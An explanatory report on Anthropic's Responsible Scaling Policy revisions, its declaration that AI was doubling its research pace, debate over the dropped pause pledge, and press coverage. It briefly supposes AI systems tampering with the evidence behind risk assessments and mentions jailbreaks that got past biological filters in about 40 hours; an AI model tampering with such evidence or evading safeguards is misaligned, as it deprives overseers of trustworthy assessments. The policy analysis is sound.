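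All four amendments left cyberattacks outside the core threats. In his commentary on the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz called this odd, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own. He also noted that the definitions in general had become more detailed.

Besides the AI research threshold, v3.4 made four other changes:

- Anthropic promised to show the fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff. The rest of those staff get a minimally redacted version.
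- A Risk Report can now describe the company's models and activities as they stood up to 30 days before publication.
- Anthropic must disclose, at a high level, where it has redacted the public version.
- Different outside reviewers can examine different sections, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section.

The rule on disclosing redactions tightens the policy slightly, and Anthropic said its first report had already met it. The other three changes give the company more discretion. Anthropic justifies the 200-employee rule by saying that some information is both important to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need tighter control, especially as the company grows. That is a reasonable security concern. But Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full text to object when the public version hides too much, and if their number stays near 200, they will be a shrinking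 share of the staff. Splitting the outside review has a similar drawback, because a reviewer who sees only one section may not notice that it conflicts with another.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic revised its account of its own research pace twice in about two weeks while preparing to sell shares. Zinner compared the filings and found that on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reported that Anthropic had told the news site TechCrunch that its current models hadn't crossed the threshold but future ones soon might.

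On November 10 Anthropic reported that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It was still assessing the data and working out the implications, and it promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the news came out through a share prospectus.

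The day before, Anthropic had released the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote there that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model didn't seem close to replacing its research staff. Zinner argued that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The policy supports this reading because it lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

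There is good reason to count expectations because, as Anthropic noted in the filing, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished, so a safety decision that waits for the scores will come too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It had also made METR leave forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment.

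### Had Anthropic already crossed the line in July?

In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite and gave a central estimate of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

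The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter, given how rough these measurements are. Leaving out that a crossing was plausible matters more, because that possibility bears directly on whether Anthropic had reached the top threshold in its policy, and the public learned of it only because an outside organisation had read the private text. But METR concluded only that an earlier crossing was plausible, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't happened by July 15.

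By October the evidence was stronger. METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and found that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3x to 3x, which runs from far below the threshold to far past it. METR measured the pace with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Brinsa describes the finding as applying to well-specified tasks. Open-ended research may not have sped up as much.

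The v3.4 threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its pace. In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come from factors other than AI, but believed its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR's account is similar. As Cotra summarises it, the acceleration may have begun for a mix of reasons, but AI is probably most of the reason it continues. v3.4 also requires further acceleration to seem likely, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Much of the evidence on these points is redacted, and METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

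Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, although its wide range leaves room for doubt. Four days later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion based on its forecasts.

### What v2.2 would have required

Under v2.2, a model that crossed AI R&D-5 needed an affirmative case about its own goals and at least ASL-4 security, which had to stop theft by states. If the safeguards weren't ready, the pause commitment applied.

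The November determination doesn't apply directly to v2.2, because the definitions differ. Under v2.2, Anthropic would have had to ask whether a model could cause about 1,000x effective scaling in a year, measured against the pace of 2018–2024. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Doubling Anthropic's pace from that period would pass the v2.2 threshold if the pace was already faster than 35x a year, but might fall short if it was slower.

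The comparison depends less on those numbers than it might, because under v2.2 a threshold counted as crossed unless Anthropic could rule it out. Anthropic considered it plausible that it had already doubled its pace, so it would have struggled to show that it was well short of a threshold set at a doubling. So v2.2 would quite possibly have required the stronger protections by August, three months before Anthropic decided that it had met the newer, differently worded threshold.

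Under v3.4, meeting the threshold requires much less of Anthropic. Williams and Freund describe the resulting commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic was already working towards those goals before November, so determining that the threshold had been met added little to what it had to do.

Security strong enough to stop state attackers and the argument about the models' own goals are now only recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends very high standards for that argument, because by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and could have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic must discuss, where relevant, whether it is meeting the recommendations in its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027.

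The determination also leaves a gap in the rule on outside review, which applies only when a report covers a "highly capable" model. In November Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold through its overall pace and its future models, but it didn't name any model that had crossed it. It could argue that a report covering only its current models doesn't trigger the rule. The Trust could close the gap by using the power it gained in v3.2 to request a review.

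### How people reacted

The general press covered METR's findings before Anthropic made its determination. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz, a specialist commentator, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

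The harshest response came on November 18 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised an open statement signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates, among others. The signatories called for curbs on Anthropic's political influence and rejected its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the company of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre, its president, wrote that Anthropic's safety commitments "are not worth the blogs they are posted on" and urged the company to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for laws that would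 also bind its competitors.

Anthropic's own words support the institute's criticism. In September Dario Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The institute understated its case by quoting the November 2 wording, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, eight days after the company said it had done so.

The institute also accused Anthropic of removing "key tripwires" for recursive self-improvement from the RSP. Anthropic did drop AI R&D-4 in February. The accusation is less accurate for the acceleration threshold, which is still in the policy and which Anthropic has now declared met, though the company removed most of its consequences and in July made it harder to reach.

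Anthropic began a pause on general releases at the end of November. Nothing in v3.4 clearly required it, though the company says in that version that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover. The pause doesn't by itself limit Anthropic's internal use of its strongest models, and that use is what is speeding up its research.

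## Did Anthropic break a promise?

The RSP always allowed Anthropic to amend it, so v3.0 did not break the policy's rules. But in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic employees told people that the pause commitment was binding, and the company let them go on believing it. That was a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, and Anthropic broke it.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Some of his sharpest critics accept that Anthropic could never have met the old requirements. The two sides still disagree about how much blame Anthropic deserves and whether the new policy will reduce risk more than the old one.

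### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Jared Kaplan told TIME he doubted that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to an excerpt in Issuepedia's wiki entry *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

Karnofsky (2026) gave a long answer the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he described as his own view and not the company's. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for this rewrite a month later.

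He argues that the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. Getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a main goal, he says. The policies could serve these three purposes without an ironclad promise, because companies work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own published standards.

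He then argues that a target motivates people only if they can reach it. Protecting Claude against jailbreaks was hard but possible, and he thinks Anthropic wouldn't have got as far without the RSP. The RSP was largely why researchers prioritised the Constitutional Classifiers, and it gave busy teams elsewhere in the company a reason to help. The results on security were more mixed. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thought stopping them was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the less strict interpretation even without its cap on outgoing data.

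Most people understood the next level of the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model crossed the thresholds for advanced weapons help or AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. In his view, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline never arrived.

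Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects critics' common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would rather slow down together but none dares to go first. He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A company that paused in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. Nine months after putting Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

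Karnofsky's last point was about honesty. The old policy would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models hadn't crossed them yet. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky advised the company on these judgments, and his admission supports two different remedies. His was to remove most of the consequences of crossing a threshold. The other is to let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed it. He wants regular outside review of Risk Reports, but he calls it experimental and thinks few organisations are independent enough to do it. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that would do the reviewing.

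### Did the text permit the change?

The RSP gave Anthropic two ways out of its commitments. One was the amendment procedure, which Anthropic used for v3.0 as it had for every earlier revision. The other was the competitor clause, which let the company relax its safeguards without changing the policy. Its first two versions differ a great deal:

| | v1.0 (2023) | v2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it, where AI would help with the defence | Another leading developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so seriously endangers the world |
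| What Anthropic may do | Loosen its own restrictions | Lower its required safeguards, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small |
| What it must do in return | Consult governments | Admit the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate |

Williams and Freund conclude from the v2.0 wording that all of Anthropic's old commitments were conditional in principle. Karnofsky similarly says the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Their reading is fair for v2.0 but a stretch for v1.0, whose exception seems meant for something like a war.

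Anthropic didn't invoke the clause in February 2026, and it's unclear whether it could have. It would have had to show that a particular rival had reached a threshold without equivalent protections and was endangering the world. In April, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the old clause let Anthropic follow a reckless rival over a threshold, whereas v3.0 lets it cross first unless it has a clear lead. He thought a company whose promise depends on what others do should have said so from the start.

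Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, the ambitious old safeguards and the achievable new Roadmap. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone, and thought other developers would instead learn that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. He preferred to show them a "principled revision".

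The old route had one advantage for the public, because Anthropic would have had to make an admission to use its exemption. When METR proposed such clauses in 2023, it called for an even blunter admission, in which a company would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that wording was too strong. Under v3.0, Anthropic must give a milder explanation in its Risk Report, and only when it defends a decision partly by comparing itself with competitors.

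The policy's text permitted the change, but the right to amend a promise doesn't answer people who complain that it was broken. Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages. A week later, the website uses a clause about updating its privacy policy, shares the messages, and tells angry users that the promise is no longer in the text. The comparison illustrates the complaint, though it is hard on Anthropic, which announced its change before reaching the point where the old rule would clearly have applied.

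### What did employees tell people?

Habryka had pressed Anthropic staff on this for years. He believed the company had already broken an informal promise not to push forward the state of the art, which many employees denied ever making. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was different because it bound the company "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and that Habryka should hold Anthropic to its thresholds.

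Some employees also told Habryka that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't achieve it. Habryka, who has an amateur background in computer security, answered that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would rewrite the standard before having to meet it. By his account, nearly everyone dismissed this, and several people told him to defer to Anthropic's security chief.

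These are one man's recollections of private conversations, and he is a longstanding critic of the company. He also had a public example from soon after v1.0 came out, when a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the policy's commitment to pause, and called the complaint an exceedingly lazy take. Hubinger disclosed in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right* that he had helped draft the policy.

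When Habryka brought the reply up in 2026, Hubinger said it was irrelevant to the dispute. He said he had been answering the critic's claim that the policy didn't specify where the lines were, which it did, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. He added that he had always tied the value of these policies to governments turning them into law, which now looked extremely unlikely, so people should indeed expect less of them.

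Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed with Hubinger that the quotation was out of context but sided with Habryka on the larger point. He wrote that Anthropic's general tone, much of the v1.0 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism, and he included himself in that.

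Hubinger's defence works for the literal words but is weaker for what a reader would have understood by them, since the critic had asked what Anthropic would *actually* do, and the answer came with a rebuke for doubting it. Hubinger and Habryka also set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, with no exception for a change of policy. By April 2026 the market's probability had fallen to about zero.

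Thomas's testimony matters most here because he had no reason to exaggerate. Together with Karnofsky's own concession, it establishes that employees gave a misleading impression, but Habryka's account doesn't show that they meant to.

### Had Karnofsky changed his mind?

Habryka exempted Karnofsky from his complaint, saying Karnofsky had been clear and consistent about the RSP for years. Another commenter disagreed and quoted two of Karnofsky's earlier pieces.

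In his 2023 post *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky was excited about responsible scaling policies because people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree to pause under certain conditions. He thought that agreement would make good regulation easier to pass. He also wrote that in a world that shared his views, it might be right to spend decades or more pausing, or alternating pauses with small steps forward.

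The second is a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In it he described commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", under which a company would, if needed, delay development or deployment until the safeguards were ready. But he also warned that responsible companies might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. He suggested that early versions include an escape clause for when a rival that isn't following the rules is close to building more capable models.

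Both pieces support his claim that he saw the policies mainly as a way to get regulation, but he has changed his mind about the policies themselves. He admits that in 2023 he worked on proposals that based commitments on what would make the risk low, even where he doubted that companies could meet them. He assumed that companies would push back on impossible requirements, or that someone would "figure something out" if time ran short. He didn't expect people to treat the commitments as fixed, and says he would have argued for much less ambitious ones if he had.

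That assumption explains much of what went wrong. Karnofsky trusted the companies to know what they could achieve, and outsiders trusted Anthropic because it had made a commitment. Meanwhile, a critic with an amateur's knowledge of security was saying that the standard could not be met.

### Who relied on the promise?

Critics argue that if Anthropic led people to expect a pause, benefited from that expectation, and knew or should have known that people were acting on it, then it owes them something even if v3.0 is a better policy. Habryka holds this view. He called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought that people who break promises should answer for it. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, though not because of the RSP. He thought that stopping over an accidental promise would look like self-sabotage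 followed by an attempt to hold everyone else back.

Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth to claims that people relied on Anthropic's commitments, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made plans because of it. His challenge is reasonable, and the critics have only partly answered it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked whether Anthropic had used the commitments to attract staff worried about safety. Thomas answered that the RSP "definitely played some role", although he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. Another critic wrote, without naming anyone, that people had made career decisions because of the pause.

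Habryka's most concrete example is about strategy. People would tell him that it was vital for America to beat China to powerful AI. When he answered that China would steal the weights anyway, they would reply that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to stopping it. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if everyone had known that such security was out of reach.

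He also estimated that around 60% of the AI safety field's people and money had gone into plans built on conditional commitments, particularly work on the tests meant to trigger them. Others thought this was too high. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before joining. Whatever the share, Anthropic isn't solely to blame for the shift. METR itself had promoted conditional commitments, and one of its aims, finding out how dangerous current systems are, doesn't depend on any company's promise.

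There is good evidence that people believed the promise and that Anthropic benefited from their belief, but weaker evidence of what particular people gave up because of it.

Anthropic also had time to correct the impression. Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of something like v3.0 in January 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February. In May Anthropic published v2.2 with the pause still in it, and a spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company could change the policy whenever it liked. Thomas objects that no one had made a decision yet, and that a company can't announce every idea it is discussing. But Anthropic could have said at any point, without deciding on v3.0, that it might not pause alone if its rivals kept going. Williams and Freund reach the same conclusion, that the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct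 it.

### Is a promise worth anything if it lapses when it costs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, wrote that, as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later always break the promise "as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with a promised ethics board. Yudkowsky also said he had been right to call Anthropic's policy empty, but a reader who searched for an earlier statement to that effect couldn't find one.

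Karnofsky answers that Anthropic made the change after a year of work and before any model had clearly crossed a threshold the company couldn't handle. He thought a last-minute reversal would send a much worse signal. Mowshowitz and Habryka agree that it was better to admit the change early. Only nine months later, however, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, and v2.2 might well have required stronger protections by August. Karnofsky had warned that the last possible moment "could be relatively soon".

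The comparison with a bill also leaves out part of Karnofsky's argument. If the old targets were distorting Anthropic's work every day, as he says, then keeping them was already making its safety work worse. This part of his argument depends almost entirely on his own account of life inside the company. Thomas supports him, but both of them work there. A LessWrong commenter was astonished that hardly anyone had mentioned that Amodei, and Karnofsky by marriage, stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic sold shares. This financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't refute anything Karnofsky says.

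### Could any company use the same argument?

Any company in the race can make the collective action argument by pointing to another that would go ahead and calling itself the careful one. One commenter argued that "cautious" describes what a developer does, not a quality it has deep down, so a cautious company that starts to move as fast as a reckless one is no longer cautious. Someone else compared Anthropic's new recommendations for the whole industry to preaching veganism while eating meat.

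Kaplan promised that Anthropic would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz replied that matching the least responsible major rival would not be reassuring, although he expected Anthropic to do much better than that by choice. He also wanted Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" and say "intending" instead.

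Karnofsky doesn't deny that other companies could use the new approach as cover, and he concedes that nothing in the text forces a company to produce a good Roadmap or Risk Report. But he doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down much because of a policy like this, so he thinks little is lost when one of them says so. He now expects companies to compete on what they publish and do rather than on how strict their policies sound.

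This is probably right about a company that adopted a safety policy to look good. It's harder to accept for Anthropic, which had asked people to believe it was different. The forecast is also partly self-fulfilling, because if the most safety-minded company says nobody will stop alone, other companies have even less reason to stop.

A commenter asked Karnofsky whether Anthropic would go ahead however dangerous its models became. Karnofsky's post says that the new policy doesn't mean that, and that pausing unilaterally might be right in some future circumstances. He has a private document describing those circumstances, which he might publish one day, but he has little confidence that anyone could write the conditions down well enough to commit to them. Habryka urged him to publish it anyway. Publishing it would have been a useful compromise, since outsiders could have judged Anthropic's reasoning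 without binding the company to anything.

Critics also dispute the premise that Anthropic has no influence over political support for a slowdown. One commenter argued that its leaders had helped close off the idea by dismissing pauses in their essays, and that they should have been protesting loudly if competition was forcing the company to give up safeguards. In reply to a similar point, Karnofsky said that the leader in a race is the most credible person to propose a draw.

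Amodei has since moved some way towards the critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would limit the speed of AI development, and for slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He still thinks that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he added that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". This repeats the old promise without a threshold or a test, and Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

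### Frog-boiling

Chris Painter of METR liked the revised policy's emphasis on transparent risk reporting and on roadmaps that the public can check, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. But he also took the change as evidence that Anthropic was shifting into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk couldn't keep up with the models.

He worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds were supposed to set off that alarm. Events since then fit his description fairly well. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic twice reported a higher risk than before and then declared that its AI research threshold had been met. It disclosed each step, and none required it to stop.

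Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and that a Risk Report that found the danger too high but still justified a release wouldn't get the same reaction. They were less worried than others because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

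They came to accept the change after comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the commitment and use the competitor clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its own added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave commitments in place that it won't follow.

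Williams and Freund's list leaves out at least one option. Anthropic could have kept a pause that applied only under conditions it was willing to meet, such as requiring outside agreement before it crossed the highest threshold. They suggest a modest version of this, a board vote before the release of very capable models. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, as Anthropic's own logic implies, the company should push for it harder than it has. Their approval depended on how Anthropic carried out the new policy, and on whether other companies copied its reports and not just its retreat.

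### Calvin and Amodei, October 2026

The argument resumed in the autumn after a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked. On October 19, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company's response to criticism of the bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered him at length on X two days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

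*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list of nine things that made him wonder what sort of company Anthropic was. Four items were about building computing power and using it to speed up AI research. The fifth was v3.0, which Calvin said "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk. The sixth was the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties. Calvin called this framework weaker than the RSP because it has no binding rules on internal use of models. The others included the leaked bill and a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back.

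Amodei took responsibility for three of the items, including the bill and the letter, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better. v3.0 was not one of them. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he defended both the revision and the legal framework as necessary for flexibility, and described the computing deals as ordinary business. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included its support for California's SB 53, its strict biological safeguards and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

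Amodei's best example was the delay to Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Anthropic had them in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

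The example supports Karnofsky's case more than Amodei seems to have noticed. Most of the delay came after v3.0 had removed the pause, and it concerned cyberattacks, which v3.0 had also dropped from the policy. Anthropic therefore waited without any RSP rule requiring it to. Mowshowitz cautions that other considerations partly forced the company's decisions in several of Amodei's examples.

But Calvin was asking what would hold Anthropic back if its leaders didn't want to wait, and a list of their good decisions doesn't answer his question. That situation is why people wanted a binding commitment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough, which fits this exchange.

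### Does the new policy reduce risk more?

Karnofsky compares the Roadmap to a runner who runs faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He expects that embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews will be enough to make staff meet the Roadmap's goals, without the threat of halting development. Anthropic finished its jailbreak-finding system almost three months early, which is encouraging, but that goal didn't require anyone to delay a product, and a goal that does will be a harder test.

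His claim about incentives has had a better test. He predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once honesty had less severe consequences, and in November it declared that it had met its AI research threshold. It would probably have been less willing to do so if that had meant halting development. But the pressure hasn't gone away. In August, when a declaration no longer carried the old penalty, Anthropic was still more definite in its public report than in its private one that AI wasn't yet doubling the pace of research.

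People disagree about how well the old policy worked, even where Karnofsky counts it as a success. Habryka thought anyone could jailbreak basically any model in about ten hours, which would hardly slow down a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. Other commenters pointed out that a well-known case he relied on involved sarin, a chemical weapon that Anthropic's protections didn't cover at the time, and one of the people behind that test confirmed the mistake. The same team later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and Anthropic fixed the flaw after they reported it. Habryka conceded that he might be wrong. A jailbreak that takes experts 40 hours is a real obstacle for an amateur but would do little to stop a determined group.

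In April, Mowshowitz, who thought the new policy did not constrain Anthropic, said he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period and lost something important by doing so. Anthropic began a pause on general releases at the end of November, but by early December it had lasted only days, too short to meet his condition.

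## How did the press report the revisions?

Only one of Anthropic's eight revisions, v3.0, seems to have become general news, and Anthropic started that story by giving TIME an interview. Technology and business reporters had covered v2.0 and v2.1 as improvements. The promises Anthropic loosened in spring 2025 drew attention only through Garrison Lovely's article in Obsolete and *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2025), a set of short forum posts.

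### How quickly did outsiders notice?

The table has separate columns for coverage of a new version and coverage of what Anthropic removed from it, because removals are harder to notice. It counts days from the date a version took effect. Established outlets are news organisations and trade publications, not forums, newsletters or personal blogs. A story that several sites reprinted counts once, and an undated story counts if its writer treated the revision as fresh news.

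| Version | How Anthropic announced it | First outside report | First outside report of a loosened rule | Established outlets within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.0 | Blog post and web page entry | Same day, VentureBeat | Apparently within days, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* | Four, all technology or trade |
| v2.1 | Web page entry | Same day, CNBC | 52 days, Obsolete | Two, both business news |
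| v2.2 | Web page entry and redline | Eight days, Obsolete, in passing | Nine days, Greenblatt | None found |
| v3.0 | Blog post and interview with TIME | Same day, TIME | Same day, TIME | At least 12 |
| v3.1 | Web page entry and redline | Within six days, a Korean-language site | None found | None found |
| v3.2 | Web page entry and redline | None found | None found (it mostly tightened the policy) | None found |
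| v3.3 | Web page entry and redline | Undated, a small technology site | None found | None found |
| v3.4 | Web page entry and redline | None found | None found | None found |

These counts come from ordinary web searches, not a news archive, so they are minimums. Such searches can miss paywalled stories, broadcasts and posts on X, where Greenblatt's criticism first appeared. Someone may have spotted either of the 2025 changes earlier than the table suggests. The counts for v3.1 to v3.4 come from a single query, so "none found" is weak evidence that nobody wrote about them. The figure for v3.0 leaves out two stories that turned up only in summaries that didn't name the outlet.

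The v2.1 row has the widest gap between what changed and what the press reported. CNBC covered the revision on the day it took effect. *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, NBC Miami's reprint of the CNBC story, reported that Anthropic would add protections before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. MT Newswires' *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Updates AI Safety Policy With New Protections* (2025) followed the next morning. Neither story mentioned that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Both closely follow Anthropic's web page, which also left this out. CNBC first reported some measures from October 2024 as new and later ran a correction.

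Lovely found the dropped promise by comparing the 2023 text with the current one. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4, and TIME had its own story that day, with an interview with Jared Kaplan about the new ASL-3 protections. According to Obsolete, TIME published that story early, took it down and restored it about three hours later, apparently after a mix-up over time zones. Lovely argued that real transparency would mean clearly flagging any change significant enough to need the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. But Anthropic consults the Trust on every revision and doesn't need its approval. A more useful rule would be for the short public summary to name every promise Anthropic removes.

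Lovely also noted that Anthropic had updated the policy on May 14, but he didn't say what the update did. Greenblatt explained it the next day. Anthropic had disclosed this change better than the previous one, but no established outlet seems to have reported it, probably because a footnote about which employees count as insiders is hard to turn into a news story.

The 2026 amendments got even less attention. Picklee, a Korean-language site, explained both of v3.1's clarifications accurately. Its writer took them as a sign that AI companies' safety policies were changing from statements of principle into working rules that decide whether research or a release can go ahead. That was a generous reading, since Anthropic had removed the pause five weeks earlier. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) confirmed that v3.3 existed and found the frequency of the policy's changes more interesting than anything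 else about it. The site added that some details of the new threshold seemed to be redacted or covered in a "separately distributed redline", although Anthropic had linked that redline on the page the site cited.

No report from July 2026 turned up for v3.4, which made the AI research threshold harder to reach.

### TIME's exclusive and the stories that followed

TIME published "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge" on February 24, 2026, the day v3.0 took effect. It reported that Anthropic had been discussing the rewrite for nearly a year, and it quoted Kaplan on the company's reasons and Chris Painter of METR for an outside view. Kaplan told the magazine, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes TIME as writing that Anthropic's leaders had "touted" the promise for years as evidence that they would resist market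 pressure to rush.

Nearly every headline that followed was about the promise Anthropic had dropped. Two of the milder ones were PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy*, which credited TIME with the story, and The Hill's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), which stayed close to what Anthropic had published. "Narrows" is an odd verb for The Hill to use, since its story begins with Anthropic removing the commitment altogether.

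Several reporters treated the change mainly as a business story. Purnell, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, called it "one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the AI industry yet" and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and that OpenAI had earlier dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The story also mentioned Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who had left Anthropic that month with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The passages Bloomberg quoted from the letter aren't about the RSP, and Sharma didn't immediately respond to a question about the change. Mentioning the resignation suggests a connection to the change that the story doesn't establish.

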